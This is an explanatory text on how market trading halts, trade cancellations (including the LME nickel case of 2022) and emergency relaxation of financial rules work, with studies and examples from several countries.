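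One study covered the 500 most valuable listed companies from 2014 to 2021, with about 873,000 observations, each for one company on one trading day. Roughly 9 percent of these began with a pause at the morning opening, and the median pause lasted three minutes. In a simple comparison, volatility was higher after pauses. After correcting for why the pauses occurred, the study found that volatility was about 31 percent lower in the first half-hour of trading. The effect faded but was still about 10 percent an hour and a half later. Spreads were also narrower, by about 0.08 percent of the share price.

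Toyota's shares on 13 March 2020 show how a pause can help. They had closed at 6,309 yen the day before. At 9:00 a.m. the waiting orders would have produced a price of 5,850 yen, a fall of 7.3 percent and well outside the permitted range. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the range every three minutes while new orders came in. Trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, down 6.1 percent. Across all the pauses, traders reversed about 14 percent of the initial move before trading began, mainly by submitting new orders in the opposite direction at prices good enough to move the market.

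The two studies used different methods and measured different things. Tokyo's thresholds are mostly between 1.5 and 3 percent, and the companies in the sample are large. The American pauses generally require a move of at least 5 percent and mostly affect smaller companies with fewer buyers. Kasahara and Yamada acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from the markets. They found no magnet effect, but most of the pauses they studied came before the first trade of the day, when nobody could rush to trade before the pause.

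### One share or the whole market

In Tokyo, pauses worked less well after price falls, in shares that were already volatile, and on days when the whole market moved sharply. Similarly, the World Federation of Exchanges found that in March 2020, traders who supply buy and sell orders were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in one share.

We should expect this if pauses work by attracting buyers. When one airline's shares fall 10 percent, a buyer can check whether other airlines have fallen too, and can limit her risk by selling shares in a competitor. If everything has fallen 10 percent, she has no such benchmark and may be short of cash herself. Market-wide halts therefore happen when a pause is least likely to attract buyers and when its failure would do the most damage.

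A trading halt in one share may help the rest of the market even if it does not help that share. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, studied single-share suspensions in July and August 2011, and used accidental differences in the length of the reopening auctions to test whether more time helped. Longer auctions made trading in the suspended share worse when its price had been falling, and had no clear effect when it had been rising. Suspending one large company's shares reduced the spread of disorderly trading to other large companies in falling markets, but increased it in rising markets.

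### Halts in the laboratory

Experimenters can run the same market with and without a halt, and they know the asset's true value because they set it. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* used nine markets to compare three rules. A large price move closed the market under the first rule and halted trading temporarily under the second. Under the third, trading was never interrupted.

The rules made no difference to traders' profits or to how far prices strayed from the asset's true value, though nine markets are too few to rule out a small benefit or harm to prices. Differences in what participants knew mattered much more. The threat of closure did make participants trade earlier, as Subrahmanyam predicted. This suggests that people worry most about losing the chance to trade altogether, which fits the rush that followed the first halts in China.

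In *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (2020), Magnani and Munro tested whether a pause in trading helps because investors learn something during it. Participants feared a shock that would make everyone need cash, and received news about whether it was coming. Circuit breakers were more useful when the news was reliable enough to show participants that their fears were mistaken, and could make trading worse when it was unreliable. The laboratory experiment can't reproduce the fear of losing one's savings, but it isolates the effect of reliable news, which investors often don't get during real halts.

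### Errors and real news

A short pause is well suited to a price move caused by an error. If a faulty program has pushed a price down, the correct price is still roughly what it was a few minutes earlier, and buyers only need time to notice. After real news, nobody knows the correct price yet, and a halt keeps people from finding it through trading.

The length of the pause also matters. In *Nasdaq trading halts*, Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) studied halts that Nasdaq called to give investors time to absorb company news. When trading resumed the same day after only five minutes of quotations, spreads more than doubled and volatility was over nine times its normal level. When halts lasted until the next day and allowed 90 minutes of quotations, spreads did not change significantly and volatility rose much less. These results may not contradict the London evidence that longer auctions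 did harm, because the London suspensions followed price moves, and waiting longer wouldn't necessarily have brought any news.

Prices can also be wrong when the news is real. *Breaking news*, a 2026 paper on S&P 500 futures, found that prices usually overshoot after a major announcement before settling. An overshoot is a reason to pause trading, but a simple circuit breaker can't distinguish an overshoot from a justified fall, so it delays both.

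### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea had more market-wide trading halts in 2026 than in the previous quarter of a century. The exchange halted its main market, the KOSPI, 13 times between 2000 and mid-July 2026, and seven of those halts were in 2026, according to *KOSPI Circuit Breakers Seven Times This Year Alone* (Choi, 2026). More followed on 28 and 29 July, 15 October and 6 November. Newspapers disagree about the total. *KOSPI Plunges 8%, Triggering Circuit Breaker* (NewsTomato, 2026) counted the 28 July halt as the year's eighth, but *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) counted the 29 July halt as the eighth. *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Herald, 2026) counted the November halt as the tenth, so the true total is probably ten or eleven.

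Pauses in single shares also became more common. The exchange recorded 29,357 in the first half of 2026, above the previous record of 24,401 in the first half of 2020, according to Prokerala's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). Each pause replaced continuous trading with a two-minute auction.

The market reacted inconsistently to the halts. On 23 June the exchange stopped trading at 2:33 p.m. with the index down 8.07 percent. The index closed about 10 percent down, then rebounded over the next two days. Kim (2026), in *KOSPI Gives Back Its Gains in a Day*, reports another halt on 26 June, when the index recovered to close between 5 and 6 percent down. On 7 July the index fell 8 percent but recovered to close 4.9 percent down, then lost another 5.4 percent the next day.

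Choi notes that the KOSPI rose on the day after nine of its first 12 halts. The halts may not have caused these gains, since share prices sometimes bounce after a very large fall even without a halt. Researchers could learn more by comparing the halts with days when the index fell almost 8 percent and trading continued. South Korea has had so many halts in one year that it now has unusually good data for this comparison.

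Investors in these months were reacting to real doubts, including whether AI spending would keep supporting the share prices of chipmakers such as Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. But Choi quotes an analyst who thinks leveraged funds and other automatic sellers made the falls larger. Five of the year's first seven halts came after the end of May, when funds that multiply the daily moves of Samsung or SK hynix shares began trading.

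A fund that promises twice a share's daily return has to sell when the share falls. If investors have put in $100 million, the fund holds a position worth $200 million. An 8 percent fall costs it $16 million, which leaves $84 million of investors' money and a position worth $184 million. To deliver twice the next day's return, the fund needs a position of $168 million, so it must sell $16 million worth. Brokers were also selling the shares of customers who had borrowed to invest and could not meet margin calls.

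A 20-minute halt gives these sellers time to find buyers, but the fund still has to sell $16 million of shares when the market reopens.

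## When may an exchange cancel trades that have already been made?

A trading halt does not cancel the trades made just before it, often at the day's most abnormal prices. An exchange can cancel some of them, but only under rules its traders accepted in advance. American exchanges now rely mainly on fixed price thresholds to decide which trades to cancel. The London Metal Exchange (LME) relied on its chief executive's judgment in March 2022, when it cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades that both sides had intended to make.

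### Clearly erroneous trades

American exchanges may cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, meaning one with an obvious mistake in its terms. They judge this mainly by how far the trade's price was from a reference price, usually the last sale price before the trade. The *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, one of the smaller exchanges, gives the usual thresholds.

| Trades under review | Regular hours | Outside regular hours |
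|---|---|---|
| One to four securities, reference price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| One to four securities, above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| One to four securities, above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last traded at $40 and a trader then mistakenly sells shares at $37.50. That price is 6.25 percent lower, which is past the 5 percent threshold, so the exchange may cancel the sale. A mistaken sale at $39 would stand even if the mistake were obvious, because that price is only 2.5 percent lower.

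Either side of a trade can ask for a review. Nasdaq requires a written request with the details of the trade and the reasons for believing it was a mistake, and generally notifies the other side within 30 minutes. Exchanges once had different policies, but in 2009 they agreed to start each review within 30 minutes of the trade and finish it within another 30, according to The Trade, a trade magazine. Exchanges can also review trades without a request. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the losing side can usually appeal, but not if FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange.

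### Drawing the line after the flash crash

Until 2010, exchanges could not cancel trades whose prices had moved by less than the thresholds in the rules, but they could choose a higher threshold. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, they and FINRA chose 60 percent. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who had sold at $17 did not.

The SEC (2010) criticised the exchanges for choosing that percentage in a way that was unclear to the rest of the market. One exchange, BATS, said that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement. During the delay, traders who had bought shares in the crash and already resold them were unsure whether they could deliver them. Firms told the SEC that such uncertainty makes traders hold back just when the market needs them. Four commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it.

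The SEC still let exchanges cancel trades but approved rules that gave them much less choice. Exchanges now had to use a 30 percent threshold for events involving 20 or more securities and a 10 percent threshold for five to 19. They could no longer cite "extraordinary market conditions" to cancel trades outside the thresholds. They could still cite a computer malfunction, but only in their own systems, not a trader's.

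Fixed thresholds also have problems. One commenter warned that a trader could cause an error in one more security to move an event from the 10 percent threshold to the 30 percent one. Exchanges also kept some discretion over the reference price, which can determine whether a trade passes the threshold.

Another commenter argued that price limits "would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades." The exchanges later adopted such limits, called Limit Up-Limit Down. FINRA now reviews events involving 20 or more securities only if they happen outside normal market hours or fall under a listed exception.

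### Why Knight Capital's trades stood

Knight's faulty server traded the shares of 154 companies in August 2012, far more than the 20 needed for the 30 percent threshold to apply. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six securities, which Mondo Visione listed with their cut-off prices. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose above $14. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades made at $4.68 or more, about a third above the previous close.

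Most of Knight's trades were much closer to normal prices. Harley-Davidson, for example, fell 12 percent, from $43.23 to $37.84. If Knight had made its mistake in that share alone, the 5 percent threshold would have applied. Knight got less relief under the thresholds because its mistake affected so many shares.

That makes sense for everyone else, because cancelling millions of trades would have upset the plans of thousands of investors who had done nothing wrong. The rule on malfunctions didn't help Knight either, since the fault was in its own system. Knight sold the shares it had bought by mistake, and bore a loss that threatened its survival, but it was Knight that had failed to test its software.

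### Nickel in March 2022

The LME's main nickel contract is an agreement to deliver nickel in three months' time. By early 2022 several companies had large short positions, which would lose money if the price rose. The best known was Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial user of nickel, which had built its position in private deals that the exchange couldn't see. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed metal prices up, these companies had to post more margin or buy nickel contracts to close their positions. Their buying raised the price further, which is called a short squeeze.

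On Monday 7 March the nickel price rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to a close of $48,078. According to an independent review cited in the High Court's *Elliott Associates and Jane Street v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), this was nearly five times the next biggest one-day move in 20 years. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, demands margin from its members in case one fails. It called for about $7 billion that day, and three members paid late. The exchange's executives attributed the price rise to fear of sanctions on Russia, a major nickel producer, and let trading continue.

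Trading resumed at 1:00 a.m. London time on 8 March, while junior staff in Hong Kong watched the market. Traders complained that the exchange's price bands were blocking orders they meant to place. At 4:49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000, the staff switched the bands off. The price reached $101,365 at 6:08 and then fell to about $80,000.

Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 and saw the price on his phone. By 5:50 he had decided that the market was disorderly, because he knew of no news that could explain the rise. He had not established the cause, and he didn't know that his staff had switched off the price bands. At 7:24 a colleague circulated an estimate that members would owe another $19.75 billion in margin by 9:00. At least five would probably default, and four or more others might. The exchange suspended nickel trading at 8:15.

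Chamberlain then met at least 24 other executives online for 52 minutes to decide what to do about the morning's trades. That decision was his, but Adrian Farnham, the head of LME Clear, decided how much margin to demand. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) describes three alternatives to cancelling.

| Alternative | Further margin due | Why the executives rejected it |
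|---|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on their prices | $19.75 billion | Several members would probably default |
| Keep the trades and base margin on Monday's close | $570 million | LME Clear might hold too little collateral |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | Not given | The parties might never have agreed to the new prices |

The second option looks attractive because $570 million (or $750 million, according to the High Court) was far less than members had paid the day before. Farnham worried that the margin would not match the possible losses. Suppose a member had earlier sold nickel at $30,000 a tonne. Margin based on Monday's close would cover a loss of about $18,000 a tonne. If that member failed and LME Clear had to buy replacement nickel at $100,000, it would lose $70,000 a tonne, about $52,000 more than the margin would cover.

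At 12:05 p.m. the exchange cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose Monday's close as the cutoff. The FCA later put the face value of the cancelled trades at $13.4 billion, compared with the High Court's figure of around $12 billion.

People who had sold at high prices that morning lost their profits. In 2021, Elliott, a group of investment funds, had bought options to buy nickel at between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne. Buying at $25,000 and selling at $80,000 would have earned it $55,000 a tonne, minus the cost of the option. Elliott said the cancellation cost it $456 million. Jane Street, a trading firm, said it lost $15 million. Companies that had bought near the peak no longer had to pay those prices, and members with short positions avoided the $19.75 billion margin call.

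### Elliott and Jane Street go to court

Under English law, an exchange doesn't have to pay damages for what it does as a regulator unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. Elliott and Jane Street argued that the cancellation was unlawful and took away possessions protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. They didn't allege bad faith.

Under its rulebook, the exchange could cancel trades "where the Exchange considers it appropriate". Both sides agreed that this meant only in exceptional cases, because European law required exchanges to have the power for such cases.

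The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023. The judges thought it highly significant that these experienced traders had chosen to trade under the exchange's rules. They also found that Elliott had no possessions to lose, because its trades had not finished clearing. Jane Street's electronic trades had cleared during the morning, but the exchange could always have cancelled them lawfully, so the court found no breach of Jane Street's rights. Jane Street did not appeal.

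The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, but it was more favourable to traders on several points. It held that agreeing to the rulebook did not weaken their legal protection, and that courts, not the exchange, decide whether a procedure was fair. It also thought Elliott's uncleared trades counted as possessions, although their value had always depended on the exchange not using its power to cancel. Elliott complained that the exchange had not asked for its views. The judges replied that a proper hearing might have delayed the decision until the next day, and that the suspension notice had warned traders that cancellation was possible.

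The courts asked whether the exchange had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether they would have made the same decision. But Lord Justice Males, who wrote the appeal judgment, added that Farnham's view of the margin seemed correct to him.

### Stability against valid bargains

After the High Court ruling, Jane Street said that people should have confidence "that trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). This complaint is stronger than Knight's would have been, because Knight wanted to escape its own mistake, whereas Elliott and Jane Street had made none and had found willing buyers. Members worried about margin had telephoned Chamberlain that morning, at least one of them to urge cancellation. He heard nothing from the sellers. The exchange also had something to lose, since its own clearing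 house would have had to deal with the defaults.

The exchange replied that defaults would have hurt far more people than cancellation did. When a member fails, LME Clear takes over its positions. To close a short position, it has to buy nickel, which raises the price and can cause the next member to fail. Farnham called this a "death spiral". Males noted that it could not have started while the market was closed, although the danger would have returned when trading resumed. Until then, LME Clear would have held too little collateral while the same members continued trading copper and aluminium.

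With $19.75 billion due within the hour, the executives were right not to demand margin at that morning's prices. Their decision to cancel the trades is more debatable, but they had a serious reason for rejecting the smaller margin call and little time to find a better option.

The decision may still make the next squeeze worse. The independent review found that too few traders had been willing to sell as the price rose. Sellers like Elliott help end a squeeze, and fewer will sell if they expect to lose their profits whenever the price gets high enough. Companies with large short positions have also learned that the exchange may rescue them if enough members would fail with them. Knight had to pay for its mistake, while the short sellers got relief because their losses threatened everyone else, which is the kind of unequal treatment Pistor's theory predicts.

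### Would an earlier pause have avoided the choice?

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, its first penalty against a British exchange. The fine was reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. It was for poor controls before the suspension, not for cancelling the trades. The FCA found that the exchange had not trained its overnight staff to recognise a disorderly market, and that the alerts they emailed went to inboxes nobody read at night. According to Markets Media, the exchange accepted that the price had risen faster than it would have if some of its systems had worked properly.

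Leaving the price bands on would probably not have been enough, because staff had widened them on Monday to allow a rise of $6,000 an hour. Nickel was at $60,000 at 4:49, so it could still have reached about $73,000 by 7:00, the time at which the margin estimate was priced. A halt at 4:49 would have done more. If margin rose in proportion to the price, members would have owed roughly $7 billion instead of almost $20 billion, though some of them had run out of cash the day before.

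The LME's best opportunity to intervene was on Monday. Shanghai's exchange had paused its nickel contract after a 12 percent rise, and the LME's Hong Kong staff asked London whether to do the same. A colleague replied, "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe". That afternoon a committee considered and rejected a price limit, partly because its members expected the price to fall. Executives also feared that a pause would only postpone a bigger jump.

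They had some reason to doubt that sanctions explained the rise. A table sent round at 5:10 p.m. showed nickel up 66 percent and aluminium down 3 percent, although Russia is a large producer of both. One manager replied that most of the rise came from short sellers buying to close their positions.

If the exchange had closed the nickel market that evening, there would have been no trades on Tuesday to cancel. After the cancellation, LME Clear based its margin call on Monday's close and nobody defaulted, so members could probably have paid what they owed. The short sellers would still have needed to buy nickel eventually. But Tsingshan's banks arranged support for the company during the eight days the market was closed, and they could have begun a day earlier.

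Nickel trading resumed on 16 March with a 5 percent limit on daily price moves, which the exchange soon raised in steps to 15 percent. Even if the 15 percent limit had applied from the start, the price would have taken nine trading days to climb from its close on Friday 4 March to its peak the following Tuesday morning.

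## When do authorities relax financial rules in a crisis, and at what cost?

The London Metal Exchange could cancel nickel trades because its traders had accepted a rulebook that allowed it. Governments, central banks and courts can relax financial obligations without such agreement, usually under laws written for emergencies. They have used these powers to stop several panics, but people who expect to be rescued have less reason to be careful.

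### Closing every bank in 1933

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to keep one large Detroit bank from failing. People elsewhere concluded that their own banks were unsafe. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) reports that the public's cash holdings rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30 percent, in the four weeks to 8 March, with almost all of the rise coming after Michigan's closure.

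Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933. At 1:00 a.m. on 6 March he ordered every American bank to stop doing business, and for a week nobody could withdraw, deposit or transfer money (Jabaily, *Bank Holiday of 1933*). He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, according to Financial History (2023). On 9 March Congress approved the closure retroactively, which settled any doubt about his authority.

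Officials' actions during the closure probably mattered more than the closure itself. The Emergency Banking Act let the Federal Reserve issue new currency against banks' ordinary assets, without the usual gold backing. Roosevelt also promised the Federal Reserve, in a telegram the public did not see, that he would ask Congress to cover any losses on its loans to reopened banks. Newspapers reported that bankers thought the new law effectively guaranteed deposits. Banks began reopening on 13 March, and by the end of the month people had returned two-thirds of the extra cash.

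Silber credits this implicit guarantee. Economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore instead credit Roosevelt's later devaluation of the dollar for the recovery in share prices. Their explanation doesn't account for the return of cash to the banks, which came before the devaluation. Michigan had closed its banks without a comparable plan to make them safe, and its closure spread the panic. Even the successful national closure left about 4,000 banks permanently shut.

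### Emergency lending

Authorities can also lend firms the cash to meet their obligations, as the Federal Reserve did for AIG in 2008. The Federal Reserve relied on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which applies in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Since 2010, the law has required such lending to be open to a broad group of firms, so the Federal Reserve can no longer rescue a single company in this way.

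The Federal Reserve used this power on 12 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its Bank Term Funding Program lent to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds, which it counted at face value. A bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would have sold for $85. A private lender would normally lend less than the market price, in case the borrower failed. The Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover possible losses. Banks owed about $74 billion under the programme by 19 April, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*.

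### A one-day stay on derivative contracts

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. They usually let one side end the contract immediately if the other fails. Lehman Brothers' counterparties could do this in September 2008, under the bankruptcy exemption that would also have covered AIG's swaps. Ending thousands of contracts at once can cause fire sales, as counterparties sell collateral and rush to replace their lost protection.

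A different law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, applies when an insured bank fails and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over. Counterparties can't use the takeover as grounds to end their derivatives until 5:00 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day. If the FDIC transfers the contracts to a healthy bank or a temporary "bridge bank" before then, counterparties can't end them on those grounds afterward either. The FDIC must transfer all of a counterparty's contracts or none, so it can't keep only the profitable ones.

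When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, a stay of one business day gave the FDIC until late Monday afternoon to act. By then the agency had moved almost all of the bank's assets to a bridge bank. In 2010 Congress created a similar stay for other large financial firms that the government takes over.

The fixed deadline lets counterparties plan, but officials may struggle to value a very large bank's contracts in one day. A longer stay would give officials more time but leave counterparties unsure whether they were still protected against price changes.

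### Leaving a weak bank open

Supervisors can also practise forbearance by letting a bank stay open when it no longer meets their standards. American supervisors often did this in the 1980s, when the law gave them wide discretion over when to close a bank. Many of these banks went on to lose more money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million but has only $95 million of assets. Closing it now would cost the deposit insurer $5 million and leave the owners with nothing. If it stays open, its owners might make a bet with an even chance of raising the assets to $105 million or reducing them to $75 million. The owners would end up with either $5 million or nothing, so the bet can't leave them worse off than closure. The insurer would lose either nothing or $25 million, an average of $12.5 million.

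In 1991 Congress required supervisors to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls through set levels. They must generally close a bank within 90 days of its equity falling to 2 percent of its assets. But a bank's reported capital can be out of date. Silicon Valley Bank did not have to deduct losses on bonds it said it would keep until they matured, so its reported capital looked healthy until just before it failed.

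Forbearance makes more sense when a firm is sound and only needs time. In CoinDesk's *The Downside of Programmable Money*, Steven Kelly of the Yale Program on Financial Stability points out that private firms practise it informally too. A bank that can't meet a margin call today may stop answering the phone or dispute the valuation, and its counterparty may tolerate the delay. Kelly thinks nobody could write this tolerance into a contract in advance.

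### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise $2 billion. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, gives the size of the run that followed.

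| Date | Withdrawals requested | Share of the $166 billion in deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | $42 billion | 25% |
| 10 March | $100 billion more | 60% |

The first day's withdrawal requests averaged almost $500,000 a second over 24 hours. The bank could not pay the second day's requests, and California's regulator closed it that day. At the end of 2022, more than 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the $250,000 limit on FDIC insurance.

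The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually leaves uninsured depositors with losses. Officials can waive this requirement under the "systemic risk exception". The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must both recommend it, each by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury secretary must then consult the president and decide that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that an alternative would reduce the harm.

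The process took about two days. On 12 March the Treasury secretary approved full protection for depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed the same day. Officials feared that without this protection, depositors would withdraw their money from other banks and businesses would be unable to pay their staff.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the decision in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) and concluded that the guarantee had probably helped. Deposits at smaller banks stopped falling within about two weeks. But the Federal Reserve announced its lending programme on the same day as the guarantee, so GAO could not separate their effects. The cost of insuring against default by similar regional banks also kept rising until the end of March, so the guarantee did not immediately restore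 confidence.

The FDIC estimates that protecting uninsured depositors cost $16.7 billion, which it has recovered through a charge on banks with large uninsured deposits. Those banks paid for a guarantee their own customers had not used, though they may have benefited if it prevented runs on them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two failures posed little danger on their own, and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without help.

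### How judges read contracts after 2008

Judges can relax the terms of a contract without declaring an emergency. In the mortgage-securities lawsuits that Emily Strauss studied, judges accepted samples of loans as proof despite "sole remedy" clauses, which limited investors to having individual faulty loans bought back. Judges returned to a strict reading from about 2015, according to Credit Slips' *Do Judges Do Contract Interpretation Differently During Crisis Times?* (2019).

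Strauss calls the earlier approach "crisis construction". The timing fits her view that judges were trying to stabilise the economy. But some of the stricter decisions came from the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, which enforced sole remedy clauses in 2017 and 2018 and may simply have disagreed with the earlier judges.

Kelly describes how American banks used to suspend withdrawals during panics, which was illegal, and how the court in an 1857 case would not punish one bank for doing what all the others had done. Judges who relax a contract without admitting it may avoid encouraging people to expect the same treatment next time, but they also leave the losing side without a stated reason to challenge.

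### Why people don't believe a promise not to rescue

A government might try to discourage risk by promising never to rescue uninsured depositors, so that companies have a reason to keep their cash in a careful bank rather than a risky one.

| | Careful bank | Risky bank |
|---|---|---|
| Interest paid to depositors | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance of failure | 10% | 50% |
| Depositors' loss if it fails without a rescue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
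| Depositors' average gain without a rescue | $2 billion | $0 |
| Depositors' average gain with a rescue | $3 billion | $5 billion |

A bank failure costs the public $50 billion if the government does nothing and $20 billion if it rescues the depositors. If the companies expect no rescue, they choose the careful bank, which has a 10 percent chance of failing, so the average cost to the public is 10 percent of $50 billion, or $5 billion. But once a bank has failed, the government will rescue the depositors because that costs less than doing nothing. The companies expect this and choose the risky bank, which has a 50 percent chance of failing, so the average cost is 50 percent of $20 billion, or $10 billion.

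The government would therefore do better if it could bind itself, even though it would regret the promise after a failure. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used it in 1977 to argue for fixed rules over discretion.

A binding rule isn't always better. If the careful bank failed 25 percent of the time, the companies would still choose it when they expected no rescue, but the average cost to the public would be $12.5 billion, more than the $10 billion cost of rescues. The case for a strict rule therefore depends on how many failures depositors could prevent by choosing banks more carefully.

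The failure of Silicon Valley Bank casts doubt on whether depositors can judge a bank's risks. The inspector general found that neither the bank's managers nor its supervisors understood the danger of relying so heavily on uninsured deposits. A start-up's finance director would have been even less likely to see it. But she could have spread the company's cash among several banks without understanding bonds, and she would have had less reason to do so if she expected a rescue.

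The 2023 rescue did not protect the banks' shareholders or bondholders, so investors in other banks still have reason to watch for risk. Moral hazard in this case is therefore mainly a concern with depositors, not with the people who own and run banks.

### Unequal treatment, delay and error

Officials are most likely to rescue a bank when they think its failure would endanger others. The Congressional Research Service warns that depositors who expect this may move their money to large banks. A small bank would then lose customers even if it were better run.

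Discretion also depends on officials being ready to act. On 1 March 1933 the head of the New York Fed warned that its gold reserve had fallen below the legal minimum. He wanted a national bank holiday, but President Hoover would not meet the officials who could have proposed it. The banks stayed open until the states closed them or Roosevelt took office. More recently, supervisors identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not lower its overall rating until August 2022, seven months before it failed.

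Officials can also act too soon or choose the wrong remedy, as Michigan's governor did. Fixed rules would have prevented some of these mistakes and made others worse. The gold requirement was a fixed rule that limited how much currency the Federal Reserve could issue just when people wanted cash.

### A test in money market funds

Prime money market funds invest in the short-term debt of companies and banks, and their investors can normally withdraw cash on any day. In 2014 the SEC approved rules meant to make runs on these funds less likely. From October 2016, if a fund's weekly liquid assets (cash and investments it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 percent of its total assets, its board could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days or charge a fee of up to 2 percent on them. Funds had to publish this percentage daily.

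Two of the five commissioners voted against the rules. One of them, Kara Stein, warned that investors would rush to leave before a fund could stop them. This is like the magnet effect near a trading halt, except that the fund's board did not have to act when the fund crossed the threshold.

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30 percent of the funds' assets. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares daily withdrawals in those weeks with those in the previous month. Before the crisis, a fund's liquidity had no clear effect on withdrawals. During the crisis, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9 percent of its assets a day, or about 9 percent over the two weeks. The effect was stronger in funds closer to the threshold.

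Investors might have been avoiding funds that were short of cash, whatever the rule said. Li and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- **Cash available within a day:** Funds also published this figure, which should have mattered at least as much to investors worried about cash. The SEC had not linked it to withdrawal limits, and it had no significant effect on withdrawals.
- **The 2008 run:** Funds lost a similar share of their assets in 2008, before the rule existed. The estimated effect of weekly liquidity was about a seventh as large, and it did not increase near 30 percent.
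- **Maturing investments:** Some of a fund's liquidity depended on when its existing investments happened to mature, which investors' withdrawals could not have changed. Weekly liquidity still affected withdrawals when the researchers used only this part of the variation.

The comparison with 2008 is limited because investors then could not check a fund's liquidity every day. Li and colleagues accept that daily publication may have made the later run worse. But investors did not respond to the one-day figure, which suggests that publication alone did not cause the run. Only one fund fell below 30 percent, and it did not restrict withdrawals, so the possibility of a restriction seems to have been enough to make investors leave.

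The Federal Reserve again used its emergency lending power. From 23 March 2020, it lent banks money to buy assets from the funds, which gave the funds cash to meet withdrawals. Li and colleagues compared these funds with similar dollar funds based abroad, which were not eligible. Flows into the American funds recovered faster and by more, so the lending probably contributed to their recovery, in addition to any general improvement in markets.

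In July 2023 the SEC removed funds' power to suspend withdrawals under this rule and ended the link between fees and the 30 percent threshold (SEC, 2023). The SEC had found that managers were reluctant to spend their liquid assets, according to Crane Data. These assets were meant to cover withdrawals, but spending them brought the fund closer to the threshold. Institutional prime funds must now generally charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets in a day, and their boards can also charge one at their discretion.

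A promise from fund managers would not have solved the original problem. The Cato Institute's *Recent Trouble among Money Market Mutual Funds* points out that a fund could not contractually bind itself never to suspend withdrawals, so even a manager who had no intention of suspending them had no reliable way to reassure investors.

### Conditions on official discretion

Legislators can give officials emergency powers but attach conditions, such as stating in advance what must happen before officials can act. The money market funds show the danger of a precise threshold only for powers that take something away from investors, because people leave early if they expect to lose access to their money. An expected guarantee gives them a reason to stay, but announcing precise conditions for it creates moral hazard, because banks and depositors can take more risk once they know when help will come.

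The systemic risk exception uses a broad test of serious harm and requires several institutions to agree. This makes it harder for one official to favour a particular bank, though the institutions may all share the same mistaken fear. Congress narrowed the exception in 2010, after officials had used it to support guarantee programmes open to healthy banks. It now applies only to banks that the FDIC has taken over.

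An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but they have to guess when the next crisis will come. In 1908 Congress allowed banks to issue emergency currency under a law that would expire on 30 June 1914. It later extended the law by a year. Otherwise the power would have lapsed about a month before August 1914, when the Treasury secretary used it to prevent a panic as the First World War began.

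Officials can act quickly and still be held to account if they must publish their reasons and face later review. The Treasury secretary must document any use of the systemic risk exception for GAO and notify Congress within three days. Section 905 of U.S. Congress' *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), which became law in July, broadened GAO's review and requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank. These reviews can expose favouritism or neglect, but GAO's work on Silicon Valley Bank shows how hard it is to establish whether a rescue was necessary.

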